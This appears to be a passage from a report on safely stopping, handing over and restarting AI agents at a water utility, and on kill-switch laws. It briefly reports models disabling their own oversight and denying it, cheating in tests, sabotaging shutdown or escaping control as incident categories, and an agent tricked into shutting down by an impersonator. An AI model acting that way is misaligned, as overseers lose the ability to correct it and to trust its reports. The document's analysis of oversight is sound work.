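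The operator now stops all three agents by disconnecting the control network. The pump station's local fallback controller returns the flow to 4 cubic metres a minute. The dosing controller no longer receives the flow reading, so it keeps adding 1.24 grams a minute to twice as much water.

Alternatively, the operator blocks the purchasing agent, then the pump-scheduling agent, and lets the fallback controller raise the flow. After two minutes, the dosing controller has responded to the higher flow reading by raising the dose to 2.48 grams a minute, and the operator can safely disconnect the rest.

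| | All at once | In order |
|---|---|---|
| Pump flow | 4 m³/min | 4 m³/min |
| Chlorine added | 1.24 g/min | 2.48 g/min |
| Chlorine leaving the works | 0.31 mg/L | 0.62 mg/L |
| Chlorine at the furthest tap, 24 hours later | 0.15 mg/L | 0.30 mg/L |

The sudden stop leaves the water at the furthest tap with half the chlorine it needs. The stop may also hide the mistake, because the chlorine alarm used the same network.

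The example suggests that staff should stop the source of the trouble before whatever reacts to it, and let each follower settle before freezing it. Before each step, they should check that the next fallback doesn't need a signal they have just cut. If two agents influence each other, there is no clear source, so staff can cut the link whose receiver works best without it. The pump-scheduling agent can work without electricity prices, so staff should first cut the link from the purchasing agent.

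This order no longer applies when an agent could do harm before its turn comes, since it stays active until all the earlier steps are complete. In the original overflow example, the pump-scheduling agent had to be stopped within minutes, so it would be stopped first even if a false price had misled it.

The same reasoning applies to switching many sites. Suppose 20 pumping stations have to switch to their fallback controllers, each switch changes the flow in a shared main by 1 cubic metre a minute, and the main can absorb a change of 4 cubic metres a minute at a time. The utility can switch four stations together, wait two minutes for the pressure to settle, and switch the next four. The last group switches eight minutes after the first. If the danger allows less than eight minutes, engineers have to make each station's change smaller, because switching larger groups would change the flow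 by more than the main can absorb.

German solar panels needed similar staggering. Older rules required them all to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, so a small excess of power could have become a sudden shortage. A 2012 regulation made distribution grid operators responsible for changing the settings of some 300,000 installations so that they would disconnect at different frequencies.

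Plants have to work out such sequences in advance. The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from January 2026, includes an isolation plan among its eight principles. According to Alston & Bird's *Secure Connectivity for Operational Technology*, the plan should fit the organisation's business continuity arrangements. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe testing such plans by deliberately delaying or corrupting messages between agents to see whether the rest of the system copes. The utility could do this on its copy of the control system and try the stops in different orders.

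Stopping agents one at a time is risky if they may be working together, because those still running have time to react. The gateway can instead block commands from all three agents at once while staff move the equipment to its fallback settings in sequence. The dosing controller still receives the flow reading, so the chlorine dose continues to match the flow from the pumps.

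## Taking over and restarting after a stop

Blocking an agent at the gateway takes seconds, but the utility may then have to run its pumps without the agent for weeks. The usefulness of a stop therefore depends on how well the people or systems that take over can run the pumps.

### Handing over the pumps

Suppose the gateway blocks the pump-scheduling agent two minutes after its faulty order. The pumps are delivering 12 cubic metres a minute, the town is drawing 4, and the water level is 3.76 m. The fallback controller uses the proportional and integral terms of the PID rule, with a setpoint of 3.6 m and a Kp of 10 cubic metres a minute for each metre of error. The error is −0.16 m, so the proportional term is −1.6 cubic metres a minute. If the integral term starts at zero, the controller calculates a negative flow and the pumps stop abruptly, risking a pressure surge.

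Engineers prevent such jumps with "bumpless transfer". Before the fallback controller takes over, they set its integral term so that its output equals the present flow. Here the integral term must be 12 + 1.6 = 13.6. But matching the present flow also copies the agent's mistake, so the tank keeps filling while the integral term slowly shrinks.

The handover therefore has to start with a flow of 12 cubic metres a minute and ramp down to 4, say over one minute. The net inflow averages 4 cubic metres a minute during the ramp, so the water rises 4 cm, to 3.80 m. The error is now −0.2 m and the first term is −2, so an integral term of 6 gives the required flow of 4. The water has not reached the safety float, and the controller can now lower the level gently.

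The agent may also have left orders in a queue, such as one to start the night's pumping at eleven. Staff can delete only the queues they know about. A safer method is to number each period of control and stamp every order with the number of the period in which it was issued. If the fallback controller takes over as period 42, the pump controller rejects any order stamped 41, however late it arrives. In the AWS outage, a similar check at the time of the write would have stopped the slow program from publishing its old list of addresses.

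Somebody then has to confirm what the equipment is doing, because an order to close a valve doesn't prove that the valve has closed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but the control-room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. At the utility, a flow meter, the pumps' motor current and the tank level give three separate signs of whether the pumps are moving water. A person at the pumping station can also hear whether a pump is running, and CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output by other means, including their own senses.

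The operators also need to know what the agent was doing. The gateway should compile a note for them from its own log, because the agent's account may be false. The note should fit on one screen and give the last few orders, the reason for the stop, the current flow and level, how long the tank can stay in that state, and anything still pending, such as electricity already bought. It should also list the jobs the agent had taken on without being asked, such as turning over the tank's water.

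### How quickly people can take over

Much of the research on takeover times comes from driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers with nothing else to do took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.5. Drivers occupied with another task took a median of about 6 seconds, and the slowest took 28. They may not have been driving well immediately after taking over. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

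The driving figures probably understate the time a control-room operator needs, because a driver can look up and see the road, while an operator has to work out the state of the plant from readings.

Aviation gives better evidence on skill loss. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact despite little use, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The crew never recognised the stall that followed, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

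There is less evidence from industry. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator estimates the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time. The estimated probability is 1 after one minute, 0.1 after ten minutes, 0.01 after twenty and 0.001 after thirty. These figures are largely expert judgements rather than measured error rates, and they assume a trained crew. By these estimates, an operator with at most 175 seconds to save the tank has more than a one-in-ten chance of failing to diagnose the problem in time. The fallback controller therefore has to act first, so that the operator can take over a steady plant with an hour or more to think.

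CISA and its partners offer no data on how fast staff lose manual skills when they rely on AI. Kluge and Frank, in *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), taught people to start up a simulated waste-water plant and tested them again later. Refresher sessions between the training and the test helped them retain the skill. Starting up a plant is closer to the utility's problem than flying is, but the participants were novices, and experienced operators may forget more slowly.

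None of these studies involved an AI agent running a plant, but the aviation results suggest that operators should practise working out the next step from raw readings more than pressing pump buttons. If the utility has five crews and runs one eight-hour shift a month by hand, each crew gets a turn only every five months. Giving every crew a turn each month would take 40 of the month's roughly 720 hours, or under 6 per cent of the agent's running time.

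### Colonial Pipeline and Norsk Hydro

Early on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the US East Coast, found a ransom note on the company's business systems. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5.55 am and had confirmed by 6.10 that all 5,500 miles (8,900 km) had stopped. Colonial began the restart on the afternoon of 12 May, more than five days after a shutdown that had taken about 15 minutes.

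Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million of it. The company had shut down the pipeline as a precaution. According to Blount, it did so to keep the attack from reaching the pipeline's control systems, but Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* attributes the shutdown to a desire to keep the hackers away from sensitive data. During the outage, Colonial ran one of its smaller lines by hand for a limited time while local stocks lasted.

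The US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, later proposed a fine of $846,300 because Colonial had no adequate plan for manual operation. Vinson & Elkins, a law firm, objects that the shutdown spilled no fuel and that the fine may distort the regulator's safety mandate. Such fines could also make the next operator hesitate to shut down. The law firm's objection is reasonable for a fuel pipeline, which is safe when stopped, even if filling stations run out of fuel. It wouldn't apply to a water utility, because a town without water for five days is a safety emergency.

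Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, kept producing during a cyber-attack on 19 March 2019. The company isolated all its plants and switched to manual operation as far as possible, according to its *Hydro subject to cyber-attack* (2019). It had a strong reason to keep its smelters running, because the metal in a smelter's cells solidifies within hours if the power goes off.

A week later, Norsk Hydro (2019) reported that its energy, bauxite and alumina businesses were running as normal. Primary metal and rolled products were also at normal output, but with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shaped profiles, was producing at only 70 to 80 per cent. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to help run some plants the old way. A company can do this only while there are still people who remember the old way.

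Norsk Hydro put its loss for the first full week at 300 to 350 million kroner. Its *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) gives an estimate of 400 to 450 million for the first quarter, and the company estimated 650 to 750 million for the whole year. Nearly half the year's loss fell in that first full week. The year's loss was about half of one per cent of the 149,766 million kroner in revenue reported in Norsk Hydro's *Annual Report 2019*.

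Manual operation kept most of the factories earning while the computers were down, but it didn't bring the computers back any sooner. Norsk Hydro describes how staff still had to check, clean and restore every PC and server in the company. The figures give little information about the strain on the people doing the work or the mistakes they made. Neither company depended on AI agents, so these cases don't show how well operators would cope after years of leaving the decisions to one.

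### When the provider withdraws the model

A utility can also lose its agents when nothing is wrong with its own systems. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Even a US utility whose staff were all US citizens would have lost access.

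The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9.57 pm. At 9.59 the script received an error message that the model was unavailable, with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's announcement was public by 9.01, so customers who saw it then had about an hour's warning.

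Suppose the pump-scheduling agent ran on Fable 5 and its last order, at 9.57, was for 8 cubic metres a minute. The order was sensible because the tank stood at 3.40 m and the agent meant to reduce the flow later. The town draws 4 cubic metres a minute, so the water rises 4 cm a minute. If the agent's program only keeps retrying its request, the order stays in force and the water reaches the float at 3.85 m in about 11 minutes. If every order lapses after two minutes, the fallback controller takes over with the tank just under 3.5 m.

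The other agents fail more slowly. The dosing controller can hold its last chlorine setpoint overnight, but the models were away for 19 days, and the water warms in June. Suppose the chlorine's decay rate rises from 0.040 to 0.045 per hour during that time. The setpoint that suited the first day was

0.3 × e^(0.040 × 24) = 0.78 milligrams per litre

By the last day, it leaves only 0.78 × e^(−0.045 × 24) = 0.27 at the furthest tap, where the town needs 0.3. The utility needs one plan for the first hours and another for the following weeks:

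| Agent | First hours | Following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Pump scheduling | The fallback controller matches the town's demand | Operators run a fixed timetable that fills the tank at night |
| Chlorine dosing | The controller holds the last setpoint and follows the flow | An operator sets the dose from a temperature chart and checks it with water samples |
| Electricity purchase | The gateway blocks new trades, and existing contracts stand | A manager buys at a fixed tariff |

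The takeover plan can't rely on another tool that uses the same model as the agents. If the operators' alarm assistant also ran on Fable 5, it would stop working in the same minute as the agents.

Where a simple controller can do an agent's work adequately, it is a better fallback than a second AI model. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security vendors who advise companies to list their AI dependencies, prepare fallback plans and avoid relying on one provider. The list and the plans are worth having in any plant, but a second provider is less clearly worth the money. If the pump-scheduling agent saves £300 a day, losing it for 19 days costs £5,700, and keeping a second model tested, with its own baseline, could easily cost more than that each year.

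A replacement must also never start work unannounced. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian news site am.ee, relays Anthropic's notice to developers. Running Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and requests from customers' own software would fail, but new sessions in Anthropic's products would open on the user's default model or Opus 4.8. For a plant, the error is safer, because a program that automatically switched to Opus 4.8, as the message advised, would put a model with no baseline in charge of the pumps.

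CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a vendor's AI can run on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. Running it this way protects against a dropped connection or a closed service, but an order could still make it unlawful to use the local copy. CISA and its partners also want a plant's existing safety and incident procedures to include the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system.

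Access returned in stages. The government approved some US organisations' use of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce, so a utility should allow for a repeat.

Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned, though its name was unchanged. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. If the classifier diverted 1 per cent of the pump-scheduling agent's requests, Opus 4.8 would make about 14 of the agent's 1,440 daily decisions. The gateway would have to record which model answered each request, and the old baseline would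 no longer describe the agent's behaviour.

### Before the agent comes back

After a fault at the utility itself, staff should copy the agent's memory, queued orders, logs and model version before anyone restarts or cleans the machine. Pressure to resume makes this harder, but a restart can destroy the only record of what the agent held in memory. Some of the records may belong to the provider, so the utility's contract has to guarantee access to them.

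Staff should also know the cause, but with a language model that may be impossible. They might replay the faulty order's inputs a hundred times and get a sensible answer every time. Requiring a full explanation could keep a useful agent off forever, but restarting it just because the fault hasn't recurred would let the fault return. A workable rule is that staff must either fix the cause or make a repeat harmless. For example, limiting the pumps to 5 cubic metres a minute would give the fallback controller plenty of time to correct the same mistake.

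Revalidating the baseline takes longer than the stop did. After a 19-day absence, the dosing agent would need another 125 days to make the 3,000 or so live decisions that can reveal a rare mistake. Replaying 3,000 stored situations on the copy of the control system, at one a minute, takes 50 hours. Replay can't show how the agent handles the consequences of its own decisions, which is why live stages still have to follow. For the pump-scheduling agent, the return might look like this:

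| Stage | What the agent may do | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Nothing | Evidence copied; cause fixed or a repeat made harmless |
| Replay | Answer stored situations on the copy | 3,000 answers checked against the baseline, with no dangerous order |
| Adviser | Recommend flows to an operator | Two weeks of sound recommendations, including busy periods |
| Narrow limits | Set flows from 3 to 5 cubic metres a minute | A month without an unexplained deviation, plus one practice handover |
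| Full envelope | Set flows from 0 to 15 cubic metres a minute | Not applicable |

A dangerous order at any stage sends the agent back to the start. The two-week and one-month periods are judgements, and a plant with more variable conditions would need longer. Anthropic's return also happened in steps, with a new safeguard, outside testing and a limited group of users first. Perez calls this a structured reopening, which current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

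Power grids restart in a similar way. After a blackout, operators begin with power stations that can start without an outside supply, or with power from a neighbouring grid. They connect one block of customers, wait for the frequency and voltage to settle, and connect the next. Moving too fast can bring the grid down again, partly because heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours all switch on together. After the Iberian blackout, Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until around four the next morning, more than 15 hours after it collapsed.

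The utility can use the same small steps, and it should bring its agents back one at a time so that staff can tell which agent's return caused a change. The pump-scheduling agent could go first, while the dosing controller follows the flow on its fixed setpoint. The purchasing agent should come last because its plans influence the pumps. Like the refrigerators, it may need to catch up after the stop, and a limit on trades would keep it from buying weeks of electricity in its first hour.

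The pace of grid restoration is harder to apply to agents. A grid operator sees within seconds whether a reconnected block of customers was too large and can disconnect it, but a flaw in an agent may stay hidden for thousands of decisions. A first day without problems is therefore very little evidence that the utility can safely widen the agent's limits.

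## Who may stop an agent and what the law requires

After a fault in its own systems, the water utility decides when to block the pump-scheduling agent and when to bring it back. When the US government had two AI models withdrawn in June 2026, a utility whose agents ran on them had no say in when those agents stopped or came back. Several parties can therefore stop an agent, and they know different things and can do different kinds of damage.

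### Four holders of the power to stop

| Holder | What it can see | What it can reach | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | The tank, the pumps and the gateway's log | Its own agents and equipment | The town's water supply |
| Equipment vendor | Data that its products send back from many plants | Its own products, through updates, licences or remote access | Every plant that uses the product |
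| Model provider | Requests to the model and the model's answers | One customer's account, or the model for everyone | Every service that depends on the model |
| The state | Company reports, inspections and intelligence | Companies under its jurisdiction, through orders | Whole sectors, including plants with no fault |

The operator is in the best position to stop a single bad order. A provider looking at the pump-scheduling agent's output might see an order to pump 12 cubic metres a minute. If the town is drawing 14, that is too little, and if it is drawing 4, the tank will overflow in five minutes. The provider would need to know the demand, the water level and the size of the tank to tell which is the case.

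An operator sees only its own plant. Suppose a flaw in a model causes one strange command per plant per year at 200 plants. Each operator sees one odd event and may dismiss it as chance, while the provider could see about four a week. A vendor or provider that notices such a pattern should normally warn the plants before cutting anything off, so that they can switch to their fallback controllers.

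Before buying an agent, a utility needs to find out who else can stop the agent and how much notice they must give. Public documents are little help. Perez cites a review which found that the developers of 30 agent systems already in use disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

The state is the slowest of the four and usually has to act through one of the others, but only the state can compel an unwilling company to stop.

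The recipient of a stop order has to check that it is genuine, whoever gives it. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A utility can avoid this by accepting stop orders only at the gateway, where people have to log in, not through messages to the agent.

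### Perez's incident data

Perez tried to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had two language models from different companies independently code each case under rules he fixed in advance. The models recorded what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether anything could have.

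About 970 of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis (roughly 80 per cent) involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible in principle, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For physical harm and agentic systems, the technical means to stop was mostly missing. If that holds for plants, a law that only names a person responsible for stopping an agent would achieve little, because that person would also need a working gateway block or valve.

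Stops were also more common for more autonomous systems. This is compatible with the finding about missing technical means, because a company can take a fleet of driverless cars off the road after a crash even if nobody could have stopped the car in the second before impact.

The 80 per cent figure does not estimate how often stop mechanisms fail, because a database of reported harms will miss many of the stops that worked. A float switch that stops a pump before the tank overflows, for example, rarely makes the news. Reports may also leave out a stop that did happen. Using two models guards against errors specific to one model, but not against errors that models from different companies often share. The judgement that a stop "could have" happened is the most uncertain, because a model has to infer from a short report what equipment was available.

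Perez also surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements and company policies, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding duties about stopping a system. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. South Korea's emergency shutdown works only when a government agency requests it. No American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

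The count covers only rules written for AI, but other laws can also be used to stop it. The June order, for example, was an export-control measure. US rules for plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals already require written emergency shutdown procedures that state the conditions for a shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. Those rules apply whether a person or an agent runs the plant.

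### The European stop button

The European Union's AI Act is the main AI law that would apply directly to a utility. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Among other things, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

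The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring systems as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

The preamble also describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, which makes the utility's agents hard to classify. The dosing agent probably qualifies because its failure could make people ill, but a lawyer could argue that it is part of normal operation. The pump-scheduling agent raises the same question. The purchasing agent looks like an ordinary business tool, although in the false-price example its plan disrupted both other agents.

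Classification also determines who has to build the stop mechanism. If the utility buys a finished dosing agent, the seller is the provider and has the design duties. If the utility builds the agent itself from a general-purpose model, the utility can become the provider and take on those duties.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A system already in service by the relevant date will generally fall under them only if its design later changes significantly. A utility that installs an agent in 2026 may therefore run it for years without a legal duty to provide the stop control described in Article 14.

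Perez mainly criticises the Act for requiring the ability to stop a system without setting rules on who may order the stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. The wording is also weak for a plant because it requires the AI system to halt in a safe state. On a narrow reading, an agent that shuts down cleanly complies even if the pumps keep running at 12 cubic metres a minute. A regulator could read "safe state" to include the tank, and a utility should design for that reading.

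Another danger is that the law makes someone take the blame for a machine they can't control. Legal scholars whom Perez cites call such a person a "liability sponge". An operator with a stop button would be in that position if they had only 175 seconds to use it and a misleading screen to go by.

### Bills in Washington

The US proposals mostly concern the companies that build the most powerful models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and other non-commercial uses.

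Such companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages an order to shut it down;
- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from monitoring;
- it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through behaviour nobody intended;
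- it escapes control by pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The Department of Homeland Security could then order a response proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would carry out the order itself. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, and notify users as far as practicable. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The bill sets no conditions for bringing a model back into service.

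The bill would not cover a water utility, because the utility doesn't sell access to the model, but the utility's agents could still trigger an order. The bill's examples of lost control include an AI system that acts against its operator's instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure", with no minimum amount of damage. Under that wording, a single pump-scheduling agent acting against instructions could be enough for the department to act against the model's provider.

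Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, an AI kill switch bill, on 23 July in response to that month's attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not cover that attack, because it counts incidents only if they happen outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

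Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The company would hold the switch and decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because of the delay it would cause.

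The Stop Rogue AI Act is much closer to what a utility needs. It would direct the US standards institute, NIST, to write standards for organisations that run agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), these would cover how to inventory agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them, and revoke their access at any time. Common Dreams describes the standards as voluntary, so a town's waterworks could ignore them. But federal agencies, presumably including any that run dams, and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

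### California, the UK and official guidance

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that could lead to a mandatory kill switch but doesn't impose one. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

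Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists four proposals in the order for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. One would have an independent organisation regularly check that a developer's kill switch works. The others would place auditors inside the developers' laboratories, have outsiders verify their safety reports, and add loss of control to the incidents they must report. The regular checks would fill a gap in the Emergency Button proposal, because a switch that nobody tests may not work, as Buncefield's red button showed.

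Congress could limit what California does. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from adding duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors has been reworking it so that stricter state laws survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may help the reworked version.

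The UK rejected a kill-switch amendment. Its National Cyber Security Centre has issued interim advice on agents, and CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners have issued joint guidance, but neither is binding. The table sorts the measures by whom they would affect.

| Measure | Who has or would have duties | Effect on a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Direct from December 2027, if its agent is a safety component |
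| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers of frontier models | Could lose its model through an order to the provider |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | Could lose its model through the seller's decision |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | Voluntary standards for running agents |
| Changes under study in California | Frontier developers | None directly |
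| Joint agency guidance | Nobody | Voluntary advice on AI in plants and on agents |

### The case for a mandatory central switch

Supporters of a central switch want the law to make providers able to stop their models and to let a public authority order them to do it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) justifies this by the danger of systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The argument relies on four premises:

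1. Somebody will recognise a dangerous agent in time.
2. One party can reach it.
3. Stopping it does less harm than letting it continue.
4. Nobody will misuse the power.

Without the first or second, the switch doesn't work. Without the third or fourth, it works and makes things worse.

**Recognition.** The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company up to 15 days to report an incident and requires the department to consult other officials before it acts, but the utility's tank overflows in five minutes. Models may also hide the evidence. Perez cites tests in which models disabled their own oversight and then denied it, and he reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw every frontier model it tested try to cheat.

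Defenders of the switch can reply that many dangers develop slowly or recur, so a stop that comes too late for the first plant can still protect the next. There may also be warning signs. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of violations by AI agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That would give nearly four hours' warning for the dosing agent, which makes one decision an hour, but less than four minutes for the pump-scheduling agent, which makes one a minute. An authority in a capital city could plausibly act in time on a flaw that shows up at one plant after another, but it will not recognise a single bad pumping order soon enough to stop it.

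An agent's parts may belong to several companies, and a provider can't stop copies of a published model that others run themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't let the department order a utility to switch off a copy running on the utility's own server.

A few companies run most of the strongest models on servers they control, and the June withdrawal showed that one of these companies can cut off all its customers within hours. A central switch can therefore shut off access to those models, but someone at the plant still has to manage the pumps.

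The most serious objection to a central stop in infrastructure is that it also affects utilities where nothing is wrong. Suppose 200 utilities depend on one model, and 2 per cent of them have a fallback that would fail. Withdrawing the model then disrupts about four utilities. The stop does more damage than it prevents if the fault would have harmed only one utility, but it is clearly worthwhile if a flawed update would have harmed 20.

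If the harm at each utility is about equal, a central stop is justified when the fault would affect more plants than the number that can't manage without the model. Nobody knows either number today. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses in general.

The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses the objection that a central stop may itself cause harm. When the department writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. The section on emergency orders is weaker. It requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but doesn't mention the damage the stop may do. Congress could require emergency orders to take the risk to critical infrastructure into account too. Utilities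 can also make a central stop less harmful by maintaining working fallbacks.

A government could misuse the power to stop an agent, either to punish a company or to gain an advantage in a dispute. An attacker who took over the switch could cause the kind of mass shutdown that Anderson and Fuloria feared for electricity meters. The June order gives some grounds for concern. According to Perez, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that the weakness in its safeguards was narrow and already known.

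The best reply to critics of a shutdown statute is that governments already have shutdown powers, so a statute would mainly add limits. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress and allow the affected company to go to court.

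Those limits work slowly, though. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to respond. The order stays in force throughout, and if the department doesn't respond, the request fails. Only the company under the order can use these procedures. A utility that loses access to its model has no right under the bill to ask for an exception, even though its customers may suffer most.

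Together, the premises support having a tested way to stop a frontier model across many customers and an authority that can order the stop when a flaw is widespread, but not relying on that switch to protect a particular plant. Perez reaches a similar position from the legal side. He proposes a duty to keep a working stop at each point where an agent can be halted, emergency public powers over the computing infrastructure, a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence, and backup measures for when a stop fails.

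Mistaken stops also become more frequent when more parties can stop an agent, as with the safety channels that could each shut off the pumps. If the operator, the vendor, the provider and the state each stop an agent by mistake once in eight years, the utility loses its agent by mistake about every two years. A utility with a well-practised fallback can tolerate that, but one that has let its manual skills lapse has reason to oppose every new switch, including those it may one day need.
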